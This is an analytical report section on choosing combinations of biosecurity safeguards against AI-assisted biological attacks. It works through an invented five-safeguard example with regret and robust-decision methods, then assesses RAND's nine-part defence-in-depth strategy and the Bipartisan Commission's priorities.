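In the previous section's invented example, no set of three safeguards is best against every attacker. The five safeguards were A (safeguards on hosted models), B (safeguards on open-weight models and biological tools), C (synthesis screening), D (shared warning signs) and E (attribution and response). Suppose that each costs the same and the designer can afford three. Against the lone novice, the best set is A, B and C, which leaves 0.12 of the risk. Against the skilled small group, the best set is A, C and D, which leaves 0.315. Against the state programme,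 any set that includes E leaves 0.6, and any other set leaves all of the risk.

### What one more safeguard adds

The marginal value of a safeguard is the amount by which it lowers the remaining risk when the designer adds it to a particular set. If R(S) is the remaining risk with the set S, then

marginal value of x, given S = R(S) − R(S with x added)

Here R is the unweighted average of the remaining risk from the three actors. B and D each have a marginal value of zero when the designer has built nothing else. With A, C and E in place, R is 0.452. Adding D lowers it to 0.351, a marginal value of 0.101, while adding B lowers it to 0.385, a marginal value of 0.067. A designer with money for a fourth safeguard should therefore build D.

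The order of purchases also matters when safeguards are chosen by marginal value. Against the skilled group alone, the best pair is C and E, which leaves 0.56. The best three are A, C and D, which leave 0.315. A designer who had already bought C and E could get no lower than 0.504 by adding a third. It helps to settle the likely total budget before buying anything, or at least to check that the first purchases belong to the best larger set.

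Five safeguards form only 32 possible sets, so the designer can evaluate every one. Twenty form more than a million, which a computer can still evaluate, but nobody can supply good estimates for the 190 pairs of safeguards that might interact. The designer can limit interaction estimates to pairs that share a route or a dependency, and multiply the rest as if they were independent.

### Three rules for threat models that disagree

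One rule is to choose the set with the lowest weighted average risk. Each actor's weight is its share of the total risk without safeguards. If the weights are w₁, w₂ and w₃ and the remaining risks are r₁, r₂ and r₃, then

average remaining risk = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃

This is the fraction of the total harm that the set would fail to prevent, so the rule suits anyone who wants to prevent as much harm as possible and trusts the weights.

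A designer who doesn't trust the weights can use regret instead. A set's regret for an actor is how much more risk from that actor it leaves than the affordable set that works best against that actor. The designer finds each set's largest regret across the actors and chooses the set whose largest regret is smallest.

The remaining rule is to fix a limit on the risk from each actor and build the cheapest set of safeguards that meets all the limits. Nuclear regulators do something similar when they set a "design basis threat", which specifies the number and abilities of the attackers a site's defences must be able to defeat (Bunn 2004, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*). US nuclear weapons facilities have to plan for a larger threat than commercial power plants do, and some lower-risk sites have no such requirement. Bunn calls the choice of threat inevitably political, because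 it balances what operators must pay against the risk that everyone else must accept.

The table applies the first two rules to all ten sets of three. Multiplying the separate factors for ACE, for example, gives 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.252 for the novice, 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504 for the group, and 0.6 for the state, which only E affects.

| Set | Lone novice | Skilled small group | State programme | Average, equal weights | Average, novice 80% | Largest regret |
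|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0.12 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.560 | 0.252 | 0.400 |
| ABD | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.700 | 0.420 | 0.485 |
| ABE | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.6 | 0.503 | 0.340 | 0.325 |
| ACD | 0.224 | 0.315 | 1 | 0.513 | 0.311 | 0.400 |
| ACE | 0.252 | 0.504 | 0.6 | 0.452 | 0.312 | 0.189 |
| ADE | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.6 | 0.650 | 0.636 | 0.510 |
| BCD | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.700 | 0.490 | 0.400 |
| BCE | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.6 | 0.507 | 0.404 | 0.245 |
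| BDE | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.767 | 0.860 | 0.780 |
| CDE | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.6 | 0.507 | 0.404 | 0.245 |

ACE has the lowest average with equal weights, and it also has the smallest maximum regret. Its regret is 0.132 for the novice (0.252 − 0.12), 0.189 for the group (0.504 − 0.315) and zero for the state, the only one of the three actors for which ACE is the best set.

ABC becomes better than ACE if the novice accounts for 80 per cent of the baseline risk and the group and the state account for 10 per cent each. ABC then leaves 0.252 of the total risk, and ACE leaves 0.312. If the group and the state split the remainder equally, ABC leaves less risk than ACE once the novice's share passes about 63 per cent. People who disagree about the exact share can still agree on a set if their estimates are all on the same side of that figure.

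Using regret partly hides the argument about weights, although it seems to avoid it. The table gives regret as a fraction of each actor's own risk, so a tenth of the state's risk counts the same as a tenth of the novice's. If the novice accounts for 80 per cent of the expected deaths and the designer measures regret in deaths, ABC also has the smallest maximum regret. Anyone who presents a regret figure should say whether it is measured in deaths or as a fraction of each actor's risk.

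Under the limit rule, suppose the limit is 0.6 for every actor. ACE, BCE and CDE all meet it, but so do C and E without a third safeguard, so the designer would stop at two. If the limit for the novice and the group drops to 0.5, no set of three meets the limits. ACE leaves 0.504 against the group, so it fails by 0.004, which is far less than the error in any of the inputs. A limit suits a regulator because it gives an organisation a clear duty that an inspector can check, but it is a poor way to choose between two sets that fall just on either side of it.

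The weighted average should usually be the main rule, because it counts the harm itself. Regret is a useful check when the people paying for the portfolio can't agree on the weights.

For simplicity, every safeguard in the example costs the same. If E cost as much as two other safeguards, the designer could use the same budget to buy either C and E, with an equal-weight average of 0.507, or A, C and D, with an average of 0.513. That difference is too small to decide between them, so the designer would have to choose on other grounds.

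### Testing whether the choice holds

The least certain input behind ACE is probably E's effect on the state, because there is little evidence on how governments respond to attribution. The example assumes that E leaves 0.6 of the state's risk. With equal weights, ACE is the better choice if the true figure is below about 0.78, and ACD is better above that. If the portfolios are compared on regret, ACD becomes better at about 0.81. An assessor who gives E no credit for deterrence, and thinks medical response would prevent only a sixth of the harm from a state's attack, should therefore choose ACD.

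The choice of a fourth safeguard is less robust. D beat B on the assumption that warnings always reach someone who acts on them, but in the previous section's exercise the chain of warnings worked only about 66 per cent of the time. At that reliability, adding D to ACE leaves an average of 0.386 and adding B leaves 0.385, so the two are almost equal. A designer inclined to build D should test the chain first, because B would be the better choice if the chain were slightly less reliable than that.

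Changing one input at a time can miss combinations that matter. Robust decision making is a method for exploring many combinations. RAND researchers developed it for deep uncertainty, which RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* defines as a situation in which the parties don't know, or can't agree on, how likely future events are or which model best connects actions to consequences. Specialists in AI and biology disagree about both.

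Robust decision making tests a proposed decision against many plausible futures to find the conditions under which it fails, whereas a conventional analysis starts with agreed probabilities and works towards the best decision. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) explains that the method aims to improve decisions rather than predictions. The method also suits choosing a mix of defences. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applied it to munitions, which planners have to stockpile before they know which war they are for.

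A small version for the five safeguards might vary four doubtful inputs:

- The novice carries either a third or 80 per cent of the baseline risk, and the other two actors share the rest equally.
- E leaves either 0.6 or 0.9 of the risk from the state.
- B either works as assumed or adds nothing.
- D either works as assumed or adds nothing.

Together these make 16 futures. The designer calculates the average remaining risk for every set of three in each future, then compares each set with the best set.

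| Set | Futures in which it is best | Furthest it falls behind the best set |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | 8 | 0.090 |
| ABC | 4 | 0.185 |
| ACD | 4 | 0.185 |

No other set is best in any of the 16 futures. The count isn't a probability, because nobody has said that the futures are equally likely. ACE falls behind by 0.06 or more only when novices account for most of the risk and B works. Someone who objects to ACE therefore has to defend both claims, and researchers know to investigate them.

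Lempert (2014), in *Embedding some benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty*, recommends a similar approach for groups whose members hold different views. The analyst works out which combinations of views change the ranking of the options, then looks for actions that work well across them. In the example, all three leading sets contain A and C, so people who disagree about the rest can start on those two and choose the third when they know more about B and the novice. The drawback of waiting is that A and C do nothing about the state.

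Robust decision making, like every other method in this section, has the weakness that the analyst chooses the futures. If the example had left out the possibility that D fails, ACD would have looked like the safest choice, never more than about 0.06 behind. Opponents of a proposal should therefore help choose the futures used to test it.

### Scoring options one at a time

Most organisations use a simpler method, scoring each option and starting at the top of the list. The closest real example is *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development*, a RAND working paper by Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (September 2025). A journal version, *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use*, followed in January 2026.

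Dettman and colleagues arranged safeguards from earlier reports by the steps through which someone might use AI to create a biological threat. They then judged the options by projected feasibility and projected impact. They gave priority to seven strategies, which contain twelve individual safeguards:

- removing hazardous information from AI models, through unlearning and related techniques (five of the twelve safeguards)
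- classifiers on the inputs and outputs of biological AI tools
- AI agents for biosecurity work
- bug bounties, which reward people for reporting safety flaws
- enforcement of existing protections on materials and equipment
- better disease surveillance and attribution
- checks on design records before a supplier makes DNA

Both criteria are sensible. Testing for feasibility keeps a designer from spending the budget on something nobody can build, and arranging safeguards by step makes it harder to focus them all on AI models. The resulting set covers models, materials and the period after an attack.

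But several of the seven strategies depend on conditions that scoring each one separately would miss. Classifiers on a biological tool work only while the developer controls the tool, and managed access, one way to keep that control, is not among the seven. A supplier learns little from design records until most honest customers provide them, as calculated earlier. The feasibility and impact of these options therefore depend on what else gets built. Dettman and colleagues were deciding what to develop, not how to divide a fixed budget. They invite others to refine the strategies into a layered defence, and do not claim that the list is ready to use as a portfolio.

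Organisations often accept that they should choose the set of activities that reduces risk most, and that they should rank activities and fund them from the top until the money runs out. *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) shows that these two principles conflict when the activities' benefits are uncertain and correlated, which they often are. Cox finds the same fault in scoring systems for terrorism, environmental hazards and computer security, and concludes that choosing activities together as a portfolio can achieve more for the same money.

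Ranking safeguards by their individual chances of working can select a worse pair. Suppose filters X and Y each have a 50 per cent chance of working against a new kind of attack, but they use the same method, so either both work or neither does. Check Z has a 45 per cent chance and is independent of them. The ranking puts X and Y first, but building both gives only a 50 per cent chance that at least one works. Building X and Z gives a 72.5 per cent chance (1 − 0.5 × 0.55).

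In the five-safeguard example, a ranked list again mishandles complementary safeguards. When the novice accounts for 80 per cent of the risk, the safeguards' separate effects are 0.51 for C, 0.25 for A, 0.14 for E and zero for B and D. Choosing the top three gives ACE, which leaves 24 per cent more risk than ABC. With equal weights, the ranked list also gives ACE, which happens to be right, but it gives no basis for choosing a fourth safeguard because B and D tie at zero.

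Scoring options in words creates a further problem. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* warns that such rankings can reverse the order that numbers would give and hide very large differences between risks. Suppose "medium" covers anything from a third to two thirds, and "high" anything above that. An option with a 70 per cent chance of being built, which would then remove 35 per cent of the risk, scores "high" and "medium". An option with 65 per cent for both scores "medium" twice and ranks lower, though its expected reduction in risk is about 42 per cent, compared with under 25 per cent for the first.

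Scoring is still a reasonable way to cut 40 proposals to ten. Before discarding a low scorer, the designer should ask whether it scored badly only because it was assessed without another safeguard it depends on. The designer can then compare sets of the remaining proposals.

### What the calculation leaves out

#### The burden on legitimate research

Remaining risk doesn't measure how much safeguards hinder honest scientists. *Virologist Opinions* warns that badly designed policies could stifle the benefits of AI in the life sciences without meaningfully reducing biological risk. Rivera argues for proportionality on similar grounds, because data for training biological tools is already scarce compared with the text available for language models, so limits on data hurt biology more.

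Some of this burden also increases the risk. Vaccine developers use the tools that B would restrict, and E depends on vaccines. If B slowed their work enough to weaken E by 10 per cent against every actor, about a quarter of the benefit of adding B to ACE would disappear. If B weakened E by nearly 40 per cent, adding it would have no net benefit.

The rest of the burden needs a separate criterion, such as a ceiling on the share of honest requests that a portfolio may block or delay. The designer would then choose the best set of safeguards that stays below the ceiling. A ceiling is cruder than converting lost research into deaths, which would allow a single total, but it is easier to defend because the conversion would rest on guesses about discoveries nobody has made. The designer should also record who bears the burden.

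Good design can reduce the burden a safeguard places on researchers, and occasionally make the safeguard useful to them. Aveggio, Carter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology*, want funders to favour projects that serve both research and security. For instance, records of how a tool produced a design would help other scientists reproduce the work and help a DNA supplier assess an order. They would reserve the most burdensome record-keeping for the riskiest tools. They also warn that adding security to a finished project can cause delays and lose scientists' support.

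The three case studies by Aveggio and colleagues are proposals, so nobody has yet measured their benefit to research. One proposal is to benchmark biological tools. The results would also show an attacker which tools are most capable, so Aveggio and colleagues would restrict the sensitive results. A designer can count a benefit to research in a safeguard's favour, but only after asking scientists whether they would use the safeguard.

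#### Time to build

The example treats every safeguard as already built. Suppose the designer is planning for ten years and choosing whether to add B or D to ACE. B takes two years to build, and D takes six because companies and suppliers have to agree on what they may share. B then protects for eight years and D for four, so B's total is 0.53 (8 × 0.067) and D's is 0.40 (4 × 0.101), which reverses the earlier result. But B could easily take longer than D, since it may need tamper-resistant models that nobody yet knows how to make.

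Evidence also takes time to gather. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 specialists, where one participant observed that the research then shaping policy had been published in 2024 and used models created in 2022. A designer who waits for a definitive study of B may get one about models that people no longer use. When a safeguard is quick and cheap to build, designers may learn more from a trial run than from another year of analysis.

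#### Reversibility

Some choices are easy to undo. Anthropic loosened the biology filter on Claude Fable 5 within months of launching it and could tighten it again, but nobody can undo the release of a model's weights.

This difference can justify a delay even when the danger is unlikely. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a year of testing would show a new tool to be dangerous, and that releasing a dangerous tool would do 100 units of harm. The expected harm of releasing it now is ten units, so waiting is better if researchers would lose less than ten units of benefit during the year. Waiting is worthwhile only if somebody does the testing, and a restriction with no review date can become permanent by neglect.

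#### Value against natural outbreaks

In the example, E's only benefit is reducing harm from deliberate attacks. Disease surveillance and medical response would also save lives in natural outbreaks, and Batalis stresses that policymakers need tools to counter biological threats from any source. This added benefit may be very large. Righetti estimated about 2,000 expected deaths a year from deliberate epidemics caused by individuals and very small groups without advanced AI help. If natural outbreaks killed an average of 100,000 people a year and better response prevented a tenth of those deaths, it would save 10,000 lives a year, in addition to any saved in attacks.

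Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting called detection and preparedness "no-regret" capacity, because it reduces harm in many scenarios. It still has drawbacks. The US government's BioWatch programme, which was meant to detect biological agents released in cities, repeatedly raised false alarms over naturally occurring microbes, and people lost trust in it.

The value of E against natural disease also affects who should pay for it. If a health ministry would fund E anyway, the designer should treat E as already present and spend the misuse budget on three other safeguards. With equal weights, the best three are then A, C and D, which leave an average of 0.351. If the ministry is only hoping to fund E, a designer who counts on that funding may end up with only A, C and D, and no protection against the state.

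### The case for one strong safeguard

Some people would spend the whole budget on a single safeguard, and many researchers who build protein-design tools hold a version of this view. According to Rivera, several of them argued at a workshop in January 2025 that a design on a computer becomes a hazard only when someone turns it into physical material. On this view, there should be a strong check when people order DNA, and scientists can then use their software freely.

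Concentrating money on one safeguard can reduce risk about as much as spreading it across several. Suppose that spending the money for ACE on C alone would improve C until it left only 0.05 of the risk from the novice and 0.3 of the risk from the group. With equal weights, the average would be 0.45, almost the same as for ACE. One organisation could run the safeguard, testers would have only one safeguard to test, and nobody could assume that another layer would catch what they missed.

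Research on nuclear security gives further reasons to doubt that more protection is always better. In the 2004 paper *Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Scott Sagan explains how adding guards to a nuclear site might make it less secure. A new guard might be an insider who defeats the whole force. Guards might shirk because they expect others to act, and managers who feel safer might take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan simulated adding guards to a simple security system in *How a System Backfires*, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms.

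Bunn replied that whether extra guards help or hurt depends on how much they shirk, which nobody had measured. In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six achieves nothing. Bunn assumed instead that each extra guard reduced the others' effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current level. The force was then much more effective than in Sagan's version and never collapsed. With a reduction of 5 per cent, protection rose to nearly 100 per cent and stayed there. Bunn recommended using mock attacks to find out which assumption is right. A portfolio designer could similarly check whether reviewers become less careful after the company adds another filter.

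Bunn also objected to measuring protection without naming the threat, since a force that can defeat three attackers may fail against ten. The same objection applies to the improved C. It doesn't reduce the risk from the state, and its figure for the group holds only if the group orders from a supplier that screens. If the group finds one that doesn't, the average remaining risk rises from 0.45 to 0.68. With ACE, it rises from 0.45 to only 0.52, because A and E still work. Rivera makes a similar point in reply to the protein designers. He describes synthesis screening as only one layer and one of the last points at which anyone could stop a hazard. He adds that better tools may soon produce designs that need much less laboratory testing, which would make spotting dangerous designs early more valuable.

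Concentrating money on one safeguard is the right choice when a half-built version does almost nothing. If only one of two DNA suppliers screens orders, a designer who can fund screening at the other should do so before starting on anything new. The same is true of a monitoring system without enough reviewers, or a warning system that only half of the suppliers have joined.

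## A worked case: RAND's nine-part strategy

*Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* makes a good test case because RAND's researchers chose its nine strategies for their combined effect. RAND (2026) announced the report on 18 August, and its lead author, Steph Guerra, has since discussed it in interviews. The announcement, abstract and interviews only outline the strategy, so an assessor who works from them can judge the design but not the detailed analysis behind it.

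### How RAND developed the strategy

RAND and Helena held two workshops on safeguards in the months before the report. At the first, on 14 and 15 January 2026, the 22 participants split into small teams to work on different parts of the problem, such as the capabilities of AI models, weak points in infrastructure and supply chains, and gaps in governance. Attal-Juncqua and colleagues report that the resulting safeguards came with preliminary plans for implementing them and set out who would be responsible for what.

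On 7 May, 15 specialists in biosecurity, health security, AI, national security and foreign policy met for the second workshop to assess the January proposals and turn them into implementation plans. According to RAND, this meant working out how to measure success, what resources each safeguard needed, who had to take part and what might go wrong. The January group had included people from AI research and industry, but RAND mentions only policy expertise when describing the May group. Policy specialists are well placed to notice when a sound technical idea lacks legal authority or a budget, but the companies that would run the safeguards should still check the plans.

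At least four of the people who wrote the August report also wrote up the January workshop. RAND's announcement doesn't mention the workshops, so it is unclear how many of the nine safeguards came from them. RAND's *Managing Risks, Preserving Progress* (2026) states that RAND began the research on its own initiative and paid for it from its investment fund and private gifts, and that donors have no influence over findings.

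Guerra argued on RAND's podcast that events ten times the scale of COVID-19, the strategy's threshold, are not hard to imagine because nature has already produced some. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people in less than two years. She said that in the worst pandemics, the disease kills many but not all of the people it infects, it spreads quickly, and people have no existing immunity.

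With that scale fixed, the researchers assessed what different actors could do at each step before an attack, from the first idea to a finished weapon. They then examined how each safeguard could add friction at the main milestones an attacker must pass, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*. Friction here means anything that makes a milestone slower, costlier or riskier to reach. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports that the researchers used six actor profiles, ranging in capability from an individual or small group with few resources to a state whose AI and life-science research comes close to that of the United States.

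This method covers much of the first two steps of the test described earlier, which are drawing the routes and marking the safeguards on them. An assessor still has to work out which route each actor would switch to in response to the safeguards.

### The nine safeguards and the actors they target

The table groups the safeguards by purpose. The last column gives the nearest match among the five safeguards in the earlier invented example.

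| Purpose | Number | What they include | Main target | Nearest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict information and AI tools | 3 | Safeguards for open-weight models; managed access to sensitive AI systems | Individuals with few resources | A and B |
| Restrict materials | 1 | Wider screening of products and customers | Individuals with few resources | C |
| Detect misuse | 2 | Real-time monitoring of AI use; sharing of warning signs | Determined actors who can get around restrictions | Part of A, and D |
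| Deter attacks | 3 | Early warning; attribution; rapid outbreak response | Well-funded groups and states | E |

RAND wants the restrictions on tools to leave legitimate scientists with access to what they need. In an interview with RAND, Guerra cites existing arrangements for human genome data, which protect privacy without stopping research. She told Axios that drug and biotechnology companies already restrict much of their data because it is commercially valuable, so she is more concerned about open tools and data, including those from universities and research institutes. The burden of new controls would therefore fall mainly on academic scientists. Guerra proposes funding large projects to generate the data researchers need, and limiting only the most dangerous datasets to vetted users.

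Which safeguards suit an actor depends on whether that actor is easier to block or to deter. Some attackers, such as the ideologically driven groups ScholarPeer gives as an example, are fairly easy to block but hard to deter, while states are hard to block but easier to deter.

The trade-off is useful, but it doesn't fit every attacker. A group with money, scientists and apocalyptic beliefs could be hard to block and hard to deter. Aum Shinrikyo nearly fit this description, but it lacked the expertise to succeed with biological weapons. The restrictions would delay a more competent successor somewhat, and the threat of punishment might not deter it at all. Detecting it in time would be the best chance of stopping it, so the two detection safeguards matter more than one would expect from their number.

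Deterrence has the opposite problem, because three safeguards depend on it and the evidence for it is weak. The idea has other supporters. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), also published in August, builds a framework around it. The National Defense University's *A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence* concludes that the US Defense Department can't deter biological threats alone and needs the expertise of other agencies. Neither the framework nor that conclusion shows how many attacks a government would prevent by preparing well.

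If deterrence fails, rapid response still saves lives. But ScholarPeer reports that the strategy concentrates on preventing a release rather than coping with one. This gives more weight to deterrence, the less certain benefit of response measures, than to saving lives after a release. A government that funds response measures mainly to deter attacks might favour capabilities that impress foreign governments over hospital capacity and protective equipment.

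### When pooled warning signs become clear

According to Homeland Security News Wire, an attacker might try several AI models, approach several DNA suppliers and buy materials from separate vendors. Each organisation would see an ambiguous sign, but someone who saw all the signs together could recognise a pattern.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten million people use AI models, order DNA and buy laboratory supplies, and 80 of them are attackers. An AI company, a DNA supplier and an equipment vendor each watch for one warning sign. Each sign appears in half of the attackers and 1 per cent of honest people. Someone who shows one sign has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of being an attacker.

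If the three signs are independent, ten attackers and about ten honest people will show all of them. Anyone who shows all three then has a 50 per cent chance of being an attacker, which would easily justify an investigation. RAND hopes that combining signs will have this effect.

But the signs probably aren't independent among honest users, because a virologist's ordinary work could trigger all three. Suppose 10,000 of the honest users are specialists who show each sign as often as attackers do, while the overall rate of each sign among honest users stays at 1 per cent. About 1,260 honest users would then show all three signs, and the chance that a user with all three is an attacker would fall below 1 per cent.

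Managed access could restore some of the benefit. If an access programme has already vetted nine in ten of the specialists, and reviewers set aside the cases of those it vetted, the chance rises to about 7 per cent. That might be high enough to justify asking the person a few questions about their work, but not to justify an arrest. Pooling and managed access therefore complement each other, but an insider who passed the vetting would escape review.

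Even when the signs are independent, 70 of the 80 attackers never show all three. Reviewers could investigate anyone with two signs and find 40 of the attackers, but they would also have to examine about 3,000 honest people. RAND's claim that weak signals become clear when combined is right in principle, but their clarity depends on how often honest specialists show the same combination. Organisations could measure this from past records before building a permanent system.

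### Interactions and the combined effect

RAND considered how safeguards interact when it designed the strategy. Guerra says in RAND's announcement that today's safeguards are fragmented across companies, governments and countries, and that nobody designed them to work together. Detection is the main link between the strategy's parts. A warning can help the authorities stop one attacker, and a higher chance of being caught may discourage others.

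RAND has publicly said much less about how safeguards could fail together or interfere with one another. One insider might get past managed access, customer screening and monitoring, and the two detection safeguards could overload reviewers with alerts. An assessor should check the implementation plans for both problems, though neither is a reason to reject the strategy.

The number of safeguards in each group is also a poor guide to how much money each group should get. Only one of the nine acts on materials, so a government that divided its budget equally among them would give materials a ninth. That could be far too little, because in the five-safeguard example, removing the materials check, C, from the full set roughly tripled the remaining risk from both the novice and the skilled group.

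RAND concludes that the nine safeguards together "could meaningfully lower the risk" of an attack. Its announcement, abstract and interviews give no figure for the combined effect. In her interview with RAND, Guerra explains that it is very hard to test how much AI increases the risk along the whole pathway, so researchers rely on tests of separate parts.

Even an estimate with a wide range would help, despite that difficulty. A strategy that leaves 90% of the risk and one that leaves 20% could both be said to reduce risk meaningfully, but the first might not be worth its cost. Without estimates, a government that can afford only five of the nine parts also can't tell which five to choose.

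The forecasting study described earlier can't fill the gap, because its forecasts were for epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. RAND's threshold is about 700 times as high, and the safeguards could work much better or worse against the few actors capable of causing an event that large.

Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND centre that produced the report, says the strategy should be robust across a range of possible futures. Analysts could test this using robust decision making, described in the previous section, by varying their assumptions about how fast AI improves, how well organisations share warnings and whether states respond to deterrence.

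### Action abroad and time to build

RAND warns that several of the safeguards lose effectiveness if the United States acts alone. Its outline doesn't name them, but they are probably the ones attackers could avoid by going abroad. An American rule can't stop a foreign developer from releasing an open-weight model or make a foreign DNA supplier screen its orders.

The five-safeguard example gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose the United States builds all five safeguards, but foreign open-weight models make B useless. A novice who orders from an American supplier still faces the other four safeguards, and the remaining risk rises from 0.09 to 0.20. A skilled group that orders from a foreign supplier also avoids C, which stops D from working, and the remaining risk rises from 0.22 to 0.72.

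A country acting alone could therefore still protect fairly well against novices but do little about groups that look abroad. The state programme's figure stays at 0.6 in this example, which is too optimistic if other countries refuse to share outbreak samples or help with an investigation. International agreements on DNA screening and open-weight models should come early in the plan, because without them much of the domestic spending would protect only against the least capable attackers.

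The strategy also gives less protection while its safeguards are still being built. According to ScholarPeer, the hardest ones need more than four years to build. If B and D take exactly four years and the other three are ready immediately, the remaining risk from the skilled group is 0.504 for the first four years and about 0.22 afterwards. The average over ten years is about 0.34, so quoting only the final figure would overstate the protection.

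RAND recommends starting now, because waiting for undeniable evidence of danger would leave years without adequate protection. The argument is strongest for safeguards that would be useful even if AI improved more slowly than expected, such as screening and outbreak response. It is weaker for those that depend on unsolved research, such as safeguards that survive tampering with an open-weight model. A government could fund that research now and set a date for deciding whether to build the safeguards.

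### What the focus on extreme events leaves out

An engineered pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 would fall far below RAND's threshold. So would a typical epidemic in Righetti's model, which assumes 2.5 million deaths. The threshold also excludes every biological attack in modern US history. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the deadliest was the 2001 anthrax letter attack, which killed five people.

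There is good reason to concentrate on extremes, because very rare events could account for most expected deaths. If an event that would kill 70 million people had a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year, it would account for 7,000 expected deaths a year, more than three times Righetti's estimate for all epidemics caused by individuals and very small groups without advanced AI help. The one in 10,000 is invented, and nobody has good evidence for the true figure.

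The threshold also affects which attackers matter. An agent with all three features Guerra lists would probably be harder to develop than one that caused a smaller outbreak, so skilled groups and states should account for a larger share of the risk above the threshold than below it. In the previous section's comparison, a set without E was the best choice only when novices accounted for more than about 63 per cent of the risk. RAND's emphasis on deterrence and response makes sense if their share is well below that.

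An organisation that prepares for smaller attacks should use different weights. A strategy for pandemics barely covers toxins, but a city's emergency planners have to prepare for them. Some of RAND's safeguards would still help (customer screening, for example, can stop an order for toxin DNA), but the planners might rank the nine quite differently.

### The Bipartisan Commission's priorities

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded group of former senior US policymakers, has assessed the country's biological defences since 2014. According to the Atlantic Council, which hosts it, the commission examines US biodefence as a whole, so its scope is wider than RAND's. In July 2026, *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (Atlantic Council, 2026) added AI to the Apollo Program, the commission's plan for defeating biological threats.

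The update describes language models as already able to give meaningful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen. It cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds produced significantly stronger work with AI help. This confident view fits the tests on paper described earlier better than it fits the laboratory trial with novices.

The Commission's health priorities include better diagnostic tests, medical countermeasures such as drugs and vaccines, and disease surveillance that combines human, animal and plant data. Its AI priorities include benchmarks, uplift trials and red-teaming. The Commission puts more weight than RAND's strategy does on finding and treating disease, and on measuring what AI can do.

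In the five-safeguard example, the health priorities fall mostly under safeguard E. With equal weights for the three actors, E alone leaves an average of 0.77 of the risk, while all five safeguards leave 0.30. RAND's broader set therefore looks much better against deliberate attacks, though it would cost more. But the comparison leaves out the Commission's benefits from saving lives in natural outbreaks and protecting livestock and crops, which fall outside RAND's scope.

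The results of benchmarks and trials could change which safeguards a government buys, even though testing doesn't itself stop attackers. If a new trial suggested that AI multiplied the risk from novices by only 1.4, safeguards on AI could remove less than a third of that risk, and the money might do more good elsewhere. If the factor were ten, those safeguards could remove up to nine-tenths of the risk. The Commission's measurements could therefore supply some of the estimates missing from RAND's outline.

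The two plans overlap on early warning and response, so a government shouldn't pay for them twice. If its health budget already covers them, its security budget can go to RAND's other safeguards, starting with materials. A government that has neither and can afford only two of the five safeguards in the example should choose C and E if it weights the three actors equally. That pair leaves 0.51 of the risk on average, less than any other pair.

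## Dividing the work and revising the portfolio

No single organisation could run all nine parts of RAND's strategy. An AI company can close a chatbot account, for example, but it can't inspect a DNA order as a supplier can. RAND's May workshop identified participants for each safeguard, but a portfolio also needs someone to manage the connections between organisations and notice when the assumptions behind the original choice no longer hold.

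### Who controls each safeguard

The last column of the table gives a task that each organisation might reasonably, but wrongly, expect someone else to do.

| Organisation | Safeguards it controls | Task it may leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Refusals, filters, account monitoring, managed access | Following up a suspicious user after closing the account |
| Authors of biological AI tools | Training data, access to the tool, release of the weights | Stopping dangerous designs, which they may expect DNA suppliers to catch |
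| DNA suppliers and makers of synthesisers | Sequence checks, customer checks, order records | Judging whether a customer's project makes sense |
| Universities and research institutes | Review of projects, approval and training of staff | Watching what staff do with outside AI services |
| Health agencies | Disease surveillance, medical response | Asking whether an outbreak was deliberate |
| Police, intelligence and border services | Investigation, seizure, attribution | Identifying biological material |

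The last row describes a real gap between the power to act and the knowledge needed to use it, which are held in different places. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that US border agents can seize suspect biological material but have no standard protocols for identifying it.

Biological AI tools have a similar problem. RAND describes their oversight as fragmented across countries and institutions. Rivera found that some developers of protein-design tools would rather leave control to DNA suppliers. But most suppliers look for resemblance to known hazards. If a tool produces a harmful design that resembles no known hazard, its developer and the supplier may each think the other is responsible for catching it.

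Giving a task to more people can make it less likely to be done. Suppose that one reviewer acts on 95 per cent of the warnings sent to her. Her employer then starts copying the warnings to a reviewer at another organisation, and each reviewer assumes that the other will deal with them. If each now acts on only 40 per cent, independently of the other, at least one of them acts on 64 per cent of the warnings. Every warning therefore needs one person who must either act on it or record that they have handed it to someone else.

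The US government has become less able to coordinate this work. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a March 2026 workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where participants noted that the White House had stood down its central coordinating function for biosecurity. They now saw partnerships between government and companies as the key feature of the national response, but found that almost nobody had experience of working between the two. They also said that high-level White House interest had repeatedly surged and collapsed over nearly 30 years.

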